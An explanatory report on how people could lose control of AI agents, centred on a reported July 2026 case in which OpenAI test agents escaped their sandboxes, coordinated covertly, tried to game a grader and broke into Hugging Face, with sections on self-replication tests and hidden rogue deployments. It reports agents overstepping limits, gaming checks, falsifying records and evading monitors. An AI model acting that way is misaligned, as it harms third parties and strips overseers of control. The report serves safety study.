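# Loss of human control over AI systems that direct robots, drones and companies, and whether it can be halted

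## What does it mean to lose control of an AI that acts through agents, machines and companies?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The report is a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, and it covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

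### The parts of the system

Suppose someone gives an AI model a single instruction: set up a parcel delivery business in this city and make it grow.

A *model* is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a plan or a piece of code. Developers train a model rather than writing its rules by hand. During training, an algorithm uses an immense number of examples to adjust the model's *weights*, which are the strengths of the connections in a network loosely inspired by the brain. For practical purposes, the weights are the model. They are stored as billions or trillions of numbers in a file that can be copied like any other, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

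The hardware is called *compute* and consists of processors, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Running a copy of the model takes far less compute, so the chips that trained it can then run a great many copies. Each running copy is called an *instance*. Thousands of instances can run at once from the same weights, and stopping one does not affect the others.

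An instance with no tools can only answer questions. It becomes an *agent* when developers connect it to tools (a web browser, a memory, the means to run code or send email) and let it act over many steps towards a goal. In the delivery business, the first agent opens a bank account and an account with a cloud provider, then starts separate agents to answer customers, keep the books, recruit couriers and dispatch drones. An agent that assigns work to other agents is an *orchestrator*, and the agents under it are its *subagents*. After a few months the business might consist of two hundred instances, a registered company, a fleet of rented drones and forty couriers who have dealt with their employer only by email.

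The person who typed the instruction can probably still stop the system by closing an account. Most customers don't have the model's weights and use it on machines belonging to its developer or a cloud company, which can cut them off. Closing the account may not be enough if the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, or if an agent has obtained a copy. The business could then rent compute elsewhere, pay for it from its revenue and start new instances there. Those instances are a *rogue deployment* if the people responsible for the model neither know of them nor permit them. If the system obtained the compute and started the copies without human help, it has achieved *autonomous replication*.

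### Extremely costly, or impossible

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. If an agent orders a thousand vans by mistake, this is only a nuisance as long as its owner can cancel the order and stop the agent, but loss of control begins when attempts to stop the agent fail.

Suppose the orchestrator's copies are running in a dozen data centres, on the same machines as hospital records and card payments. The authorities could stop it by shutting those data centres down, but this would harm the public, so the case meets the "extremely costly" part of the definition. The "impossible" part applies when no available measure would work, however much damage people were willing to accept, perhaps because copies run where nobody can reach them or because the system controls the equipment needed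 to stop it. Humanity could permanently lose control without going extinct. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, all of which last indefinitely.

Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, bases a scheme for emergency planning on this distinction. An extremely costly case calls for a response plan. No response would work in an impossible case, so the only useful work is to change the world beforehand so that the case would be extremely costly instead. One proposal of this kind is that robots should stop working unless they receive periodic cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control, with the check built into the hardware so that software cannot override it.

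The definition is imprecise. It gives no figure for "extremely costly", and during an emergency nobody may know which branch of it applies. The international report's glossary uses slightly different wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which describes what people can see at the time rather than what is possible. Gruetzemacher concedes that the field has no agreed definition and that other incident-response frameworks are broader. The narrow definition has the advantage of excluding everyday malfunctions.

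According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require three things together. The system needs sufficient capabilities, such as planning over long periods and evading oversight. It needs a propensity to use them against human control. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. The delivery agent has fairly broad opportunity, since it can spend money, open accounts and give orders to machines, and its owner granted all of that for ordinary commercial reasons.

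In February 2026 the same report judged that existing systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at the level required. It made that judgement before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, in July 2026, that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

### Systems that resist, and systems that nobody can keep up with

Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial case, an advanced AI system works to undermine human control and acts to prevent people from stopping it. In an accidental case, no system resists, but people lose control because machines interact faster than they can follow, or because they depend on the machines so heavily that they can't bring themselves to switch them off or no longer know how to manage without them.

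The usual explanation for why an AI-run delivery business might resist being stopped is *misalignment*, a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Misalignment can arise when an instruction captures only part of what its author meant. An AI told to "make it grow" has not been told to obey the law or stop on request, and stopping would keep the business from growing. Misalignment can also arise when an AI learns the wrong lesson from training. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had become competent at something other than what its trainers had in mind. An AI can be misaligned without being conscious or feeling anything about being switched off.

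Adversarial cases differ in how capable the system is and how deeply it is entrenched in the infrastructure around it. Gruetzemacher calls a system with little of either a "nuisance rogue", which may resist shutdown, but not for long. A highly capable system that has only just got loose is more dangerous, but for a short while it still depends on particular machines that people can identify. A swarm consists of agents of modest ability that copy themselves across cloud services and household devices. The swarm as a whole is very hard to remove, even though each agent is easy to remove. The worst case is a highly capable and deeply entrenched system, which may also hold money and physical assets.

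Accidental loss of control depends on speed and tight coupling between systems rather than on their capability. If the delivery company's pricing agents and those of its rivals bid against one another for the same electricity, they could exhaust the supply before anyone intervened, much as automated trading has caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Control can also be lost over years, with no single moment when it happens, as the city's other couriers close, pharmacies come to rely on the drones, and the people who knew how to plan a delivery round retire. When fast interaction and deep dependence occur together, the result can look like deliberate resistance even though no system is trying to resist.

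This second family doesn't quite fit the international report. Its chapter on loss of control covers what it calls active loss of control, and treats passive loss of control, where over-reliance erodes human control, as a separate matter. Gruetzemacher borrows the definition but includes over-reliance. The wider definition seems better for a system that runs companies, because a business becomes hard to shut down when people find it useful, whether or not it resists.

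Accidental and adversarial losses of control call for different remedies. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit breakers*, pre-agreed stops that trigger automatically when a measurement passes a set limit, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. The breaker cuts the connection, people investigate, and service resumes. An adversary would carry on after the reset, so adversarial cases need measures that escalate and stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. To choose between these remedies, people must be able to tell which kind of case they are facing. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and acknowledges this as a limitation, which is serious because some accidents resemble attacks.

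Misuse also differs from loss of control, because a person still directs the system. If a criminal tells the delivery agents to carry drugs and they obey, the police can arrest the criminal, who can call the drones back. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, recalls a real example in which hackers, very probably working for the Chinese state, used Anthropic's AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. The harm was considerable, but the hackers directed the attack, so it was not loss of control. Misuse can become loss of control if someone deliberately instructs a system to escape human control and it succeeds. Bengio and colleagues note that a person might do this out of malice, a belief that AI should be free of human control, or emotional attachment to the system.

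### From Butler to a "country of geniuses"

The idea that machines might take control from humans is older than the computer. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested in a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving and might one day replace humans as the dominant species. Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagined a society that had destroyed most of its machines to prevent this. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, cited the novel in a 1951 talk when predicting that thinking machines would eventually take control. In another talk that year, Turing considered "turning off the power at strategic moments" and thought that even if this worked, people would feel greatly humbled. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener was more concerned with speed and badly chosen goals. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960)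 warned that a machine playing a war game by the wrong rules might win on points while failing to ensure the nation's survival. The article's subtitle refers to learning machines developing unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". A recent form of the idea is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a description from the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that Amodei (2026) repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

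Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, imagines a model that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can work alone for hours, days or weeks. The compute that trained it can run millions of instances, which can pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate on one. Each instance absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow it down. The model has no body, but it has the same means of acting as a person working remotely, including the ability to order materials and give directions to people. Through a computer, it can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment, and it might even design new robots for its own use.

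This is the delivery business without the limits. Amodei used it to define the level of AI at which the risks become civilisational. He wrote in the essay that this level might be a year or two away or considerably further, and that he was not certain the risks would materialise. By September his tone was more urgent. Veiga reported for the Associated Press that Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

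### What such a system depends on

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to operate at global scale. People could cut the system off at any of them. The five appear below roughly in order of how much a shutdown would harm everyone else, starting with the least harmful.

| Infrastructure | Its use to the delivery business | A way to cut it off |
|---|---|---|
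| Data centres | Running the orchestrator and its subagents | Shut down groups of chips or whole cloud regions |
| Networks | Reaching customers, banks, drones and other instances | Disconnect parts of the network, or most of it |
| Autonomous robots | Carrying, loading and repairing things | Disable or recall the machines |
| Production | Replacing chips, batteries and drones | Halt the factories |
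| Power | Running everything above | Stop generation or distribution |

*Containment* means cutting a system off from what it needs so that it can do no further harm. This does not remove the system, as dormant copies may survive on machines that nobody has checked and could start again when the power or the network returns. *Neutralisation* means removing those copies so that services can safely resume. The harm that containment does to people rises steeply towards the bottom of the table, because the electricity the system uses also keeps water, food and medical care going for billions of people. One cut would not always be enough. Gruetzemacher notes that a system needs all five to operate across the world, but that some of them are enough on their own to keep it running within a locality or region.

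The list omits people, which makes sense for a system that has robots to do its physical work. The imaginary company, however, has forty couriers, a bank, a landlord and a firm that rents it drones. Because it pays people, it doesn't need a robot workforce, but it depends on people who can refuse to work, close its accounts or take back the drones.

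## What happened when OpenAI's agents escaped control in July 2026?

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. No person directed them. In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI described this as the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. It is also the best documented case, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators all published accounts and the agents left behind more than 70,000 messages and files.

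### A security test with reduced safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets software with a specific security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the *flag*, which proves that the break-in worked. Developers run such tests to find out how much damage a model could do in an attacker's hands, so they want to see its full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without the filters and standing instructions that restrain its products. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not cover the test either.

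OpenAI later found that its usual product software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often ChatGPT might do something similar, but better evidence of what can happen inside an AI company, where the newest models run first and with the fewest restraints.

On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and never meant to release. Nearly all the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in its own *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. Within about a day, the agents had got past those restrictions and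 could reach the internet and exchange messages.

### An orchestrator that nobody appointed

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the message exchange between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned.

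The whole organisation grew from a message that one agent posted late on July 8, asking others for ideas after finding its task impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, another instance arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent handed over its notes so the new one could continue the research.

The newcomer became an orchestrator, dividing the problem into parts and sending hundreds of assignments to particular agents. On July 9 it sent close to a fifth of all the assignments on the channel. Agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the orchestrator. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test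 but would give the others useful information. A number of these agents agreed.

The orchestrator in the imaginary delivery business got its authority from the owner's instruction, but the one among OpenAI's agents had only a large budget, a set of notes and other agents' willingness to do what it asked. OpenAI had trained its models to work together on shared tasks through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to agents that had separate tasks and no such tool.

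The agents coordinated, but inconsistently. They claimed ownership of shared resources, asked one another to hold off and vetoed one another's plans. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, and the first complied. But a different agent announced a high-stakes plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

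By July 11 the orchestrator's share of assignments had dropped to about 5%, and other agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping the orchestrator at that point would probably have made little difference. This weakens the case for any plan to halt a group of agents by finding its leader.

The attack began on July 10, when an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. Hundreds of agents joined on July 11, after one of them extracted data from a Hugging Face server. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the channel took part. They ran commands on dozens of servers, collected more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

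The agents reached only software, data and servers, so the incident gives no evidence about whether they could take over robots or industrial equipment. They ran on compute that OpenAI had given them and sent commands from there to other organisations' computers. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators describe a copy of the model running anywhere else, so this was not autonomous replication. It was not quite a rogue deployment either, because OpenAI had started the runs, though it had not authorised what the agents did in them.

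### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to pass the test. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel were among those 198. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to try something outside its limits.

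Within hours of setting up the channel, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have passed by submitting that flag, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how they had obtained it. However, they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would make this check. They spent the following days trying to fool the check they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

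Wijk and colleagues had an AI label the motives that 100 agents expressed as they joined the attack at its busiest hour. It found that 97 sought information about the grader or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in credentials and infrastructure, and 21 wanted to help other agents or strengthen the group. The investigators did not check the labels closely, so the numbers are rough.

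The 66 come closest to the power-seeking people fear, which means pursuing resources and influence because they are useful for almost any goal. These agents gathered access in case it was useful, but the investigators report none that wanted power for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents got into another company's servers just to pass an exam, and the investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

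The agents understood their instructions. Their written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, and some asked whether it was ethical. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated over running unauthorised code at Hugging Face but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part. But when the investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human, they found between three and six, and none of those agents did alert anyone. Any warning therefore had to come from people or monitoring systems outside the group.

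### Sixty-eight days from the first note to the shutdown

People had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. The table shows when each event happened relative to 17:37 UTC on July 19, when OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs. The times come from OpenAI's technical report, supplemented by the investigators' account of the lockout.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time until the stop began |
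|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first note for other agents | 68 days |
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message channel, and instances of forbidden internet access | 54 days |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue | 22 days |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI repairs the affected service, which wipes the messages | About 2 weeks |
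| July 8 | Agents have internet access and a message channel again | 11 days |
| July 11 | Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face | 8 days |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks the agents out | 6 days |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert prompts the investigation that uncovers the agents | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The May 12 note was harmless, because the agent only wanted a missing file. Two weeks later, a team inside OpenAI saw agents using the channel and reaching the internet. This should have been alarming, but the people in charge of security incidents did not learn how significant it was. OpenAI acknowledges that they still did not understand this when they handled the early July outage, 40 days later.

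On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, a day after agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. Responders correctly traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better monitoring would help with the signs it missed, but it would not have helped on June 27, because the monitoring worked and people made the wrong decision.

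By late on July 4, the agents had generated so much traffic that the service stopped working, and staff restoring it found signs of a break-in. They revoked credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and had a rebuilt service running at 01:16 UTC on July 6. (OpenAI's shorter summary lists the rebuild under July 8.) As a side effect, the rebuild erased the agents' messages. OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online and exchanging messages again within 63 hours.

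They likely returned so quickly in part because the research model had done some of its training while the earlier channel existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication in rare cases, which probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea later. Clearing the messages did not change the model's weights, so it could not undo what the model had learned in training.

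Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, which ran over a weekend, and the company cut off the agents' access on Monday, July 13. It closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff instead used a model with published weights on their own machines. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it.

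OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. Three days later, while investigating the alert about its own systems, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) inferred from a conference talk that OpenAI discovered its agents' role through this exchange. This was nine days after the first successful theft from Hugging Face.

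The July 19 alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Three minutes before staff began stopping runs, an agent completed its original task. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

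Shutting the model down completely took even longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20, and reported that by July 23 it had shut down all workloads of the research model's family and locked away the weights. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version that was still handling a little traffic, even though OpenAI owned the model and controlled the machines it ran on. Stopping instances also did not undo what they had done. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, so OpenAI had not yet neutralised the first group in the emergency-planning sense.

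OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about their plans, but OpenAI made it after using hindsight from the investigation to make the monitors better at recognising this behaviour.

### What actually ended the attack

Most of the agents had stopped before anyone at OpenAI knew that they had attacked Hugging Face. At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the channel stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. The investigators don't know why. They suspect that an external process ended the runs, because so many stopped together and the investigators saw no agents discussing a time when many budgets would run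 out. OpenAI's timeline has no entry for that moment. If a person at the company ended those runs, it was not in response to the attack, which OpenAI didn't connect to its agents until July 20.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists Hugging Face's daily counts of the actions it reconstructed: 3,779 on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. About 71% of the activity came before July 12. Activity then fell by about half that day, before Hugging Face had locked anyone out.

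The remaining agents still did serious damage. About 15 hours after the mass ending, they were collecting credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions. Eight or nine hours later, they copied Hugging Face's private source code. The attack had lost its main coordinators and hundreds of participants, but it continued until Hugging Face's staff cut off access. Some of the agents that lost access assumed the service was overloaded or under maintenance, and waited.

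On this evidence, most of the decline in numbers is unexplained. Hugging Face's staff ended the attack on their company, and OpenAI's staff ended the activity on their own systems six days later. Nobody has published figures showing how many runs used up their compute budgets. All of them would have done so eventually, because OpenAI had given each agent a finite amount of compute. A system that earned money and paid for its own compute would not have this fixed limit.

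Finite budgets alone did not end the group. After July 13, a later set of agents found the old messages and adopted some of the first group's conventions. As long as OpenAI kept launching agents and the messages survived, new instances could continue from where expired ones had stopped.

The incident does not meet the definition of loss of control, because OpenAI regained control and the disruption was manageable. The company rebuilt systems, quarantined a model and put its largest planned training run on hold, but its customers noticed nothing. OpenAI still called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that the abilities of today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

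### How much the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they would examine, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first notes in May, the late-May sighting and the whole shutdown of July 19. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. Most of the delays in the table above are therefore based on OpenAI's own account.

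OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim extracts of the models' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

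After their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They told OpenAI that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI invited them back to examine a fuller set. This set had about 1,300 transcripts and covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel. In it, the investigators also found that some agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions, in what appeared to be tests.

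Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and may have misled the investigators in ways that went unnoticed. The message counts are more reliable than the tallies of motives.

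*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes a different complaint, that OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or the company's employees. OpenAI's shorter summary quotes the models repeatedly, so the objection applies more to the employees. OpenAI discloses that staff let the run of June 27 continue, but not what they were thinking at the time. This is the largest gap in the record for anyone who wants to know why people fail to halt a system in time.

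### Other incidents in 2026

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had also reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and cite an incident report from the British government's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity testing. These reports suggest that the Hugging Face attack was not just the result of one badly configured test, although no other published case involved coordination on the same scale.

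## Could an AI system keep many copies running without human help, and how soon?

The agents in the July 2026 incident depended on compute budgets that OpenAI had set. To keep going for months, a group of agents would need compute that nobody could take away by ending a test. The group could leave the developer and run copies on machines it rents or steals, which would depend mostly on money and hardware. Or it could stay inside the developer as a rogue deployment and use the company's own chips, which would depend mostly on going unnoticed.

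### Copies that have to pay their way

In 2024 METR published a threat model (an account of how a particular harm could come about) for the outside route, which it called *rogue replication*. According to Air, Volkov and colleagues' *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the outcome as a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives its original task and that no single party has the authority to shut down everywhere.

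To run a copy without human help, an AI system would have to obtain a set of weights and compute to run them on, install a working copy there and keep it running.

The weights of the most capable models are hard to obtain because their developers keep them private. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from a careers charity that covers AI risk, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to weights. An agent with one employee's permissions therefore could not copy them without persuading a second person. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. An agent could instead download a model with public weights. That would be a different and probably weaker model, but copies of it might still be useful to the agent.

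An AI copy running on a rented machine has to earn enough to pay for it. Air and colleagues put the price of one A100, an older AI chip that can run a small but capable model, at $1–2 an hour, or $168–336 a week. A larger model needs two of the newer H100 chips, which together rent for $5–8 an hour, or $840–1,344 a week. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which works out what an agent would need to support itself, cites an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At the lowest prices, that would cover the small model's chip and leave about $32 for storage and fees, too little to rent a chip for a second copy. It would cover less than a quarter of the rent for the larger model. A thousand copies doing the same thing would also compete with one another for readers.

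80,000 Hours describes a more direct test of earning power, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs. Four days is a short time to start any business, so the result does not rule out an agent earning enough to support itself over several months, but for now earning money is the weakest part of the outside route.

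Spending money is easier to automate. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that buy their own servers with bitcoin and start further agents on them. A person starts the first agent, and after that only inherited economic parameters govern the network. The researchers tested the code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server market, so no real seller could refuse an order. Real cloud companies often check their customers' identities, and Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass those checks. The imaginary delivery business would have an advantage because it already has customers, a bank account and a contract with a cloud provider.

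An AI system that stole computing power would not need income to pay for it. Criminals already hijack other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, treat this as a precedent for what misaligned agents might do. But most computers can't run a capable model. The larger model that Air and colleagues used takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs specialised chips with a lot of memory, which only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have. The owner of such a server may also notice that someone else is using it, so detection is a much bigger problem for a system that steals computing power than for one that pays for it.

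### From separate tasks to a complete chain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills that replication requires. Its 20 groups of tasks cover the four stages above, and include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. When AISI published the benchmark in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. Outside a test, a model might not get that many attempts, because a cloud company might close an account after the first suspicious one.

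The models did best at obtaining money and compute. They did worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access. An escaped system would need all these skills in sequence. If each of four stages worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work only 13% of the time. The tasks are also simplified. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautioned that even a perfect score would not establish that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

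In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They connected two computers on an isolated network, put a deliberately vulnerable web application on one, and told an agent on the other to break into the first and install a complete, working AI system on it. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered questions.

| Model | Released | Successes, leaving out runs where the model refused | Successes, all runs |
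|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (public weights) | – | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (public weights) | – | 33% | 27% |

The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. The Claude and GPT scores measure how well those models can set up a model on someone else's machine, not whether they could copy their own weights out of Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems.

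The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies in a chain. They gave one prompt to the smaller Qwen model on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy created another in Finland, and the Finnish copy created one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers then ended the experiment. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second link of the chain and 6% at the third.

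Even with a 6% success rate, copies could multiply much faster than people removed them if they had an endless supply of targets like those in the experiment. At that rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to produce one successor. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so all 17 would fit into a day. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure from the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite.

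Each target server in the experiment had a single, simple flaw, none of the defences that companies normally use and the right chips already installed, and the prompt told the agent where to find it. Copies outside the laboratory would have no such supply of targets. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers that are both reachable and vulnerable would probably be the main bottleneck there.

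The prompt also told the models to replicate. As of 2025, AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests. However, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whom Air and colleagues cite, found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had the means. Whether a model replicates without being told to matters less if its weights are public, since anyone who wants a replicating agent can write the prompt. The Qwen models often refused, but rewording the request could get round this.

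While these results improved, AI companies gave replication a smaller role in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

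### A rogue deployment inside the AI company

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July incident, thinks a hidden group inside an AI company is more likely than an outside one to lead to an AI takeover. In an interview for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, she pointed out that agents would gain a lot from such a group. A rogue deployment could work on the same problems as the July agents without having to plan around an assigned task or a fixed budget.

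Such a group would not need to earn money, steal weights or find chips, because the company has already installed the model and pays for the electricity. It would need permission to start new agents, a share of the compute too small for people to notice, and a gap in the monitoring. Cotra imagines a group of 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents. She believes the July agents lacked the necessary permissions during the days she studied, but may have had them on July 19, when a later group gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters.

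For its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

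As part of the study, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. 80,000 Hours reports that Rein found a way to get enough unwatched compute for only about one copy of a leading model. He also got past the monitoring with modest effort. However, METR notes that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. Rein estimated that a model behaving this way would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

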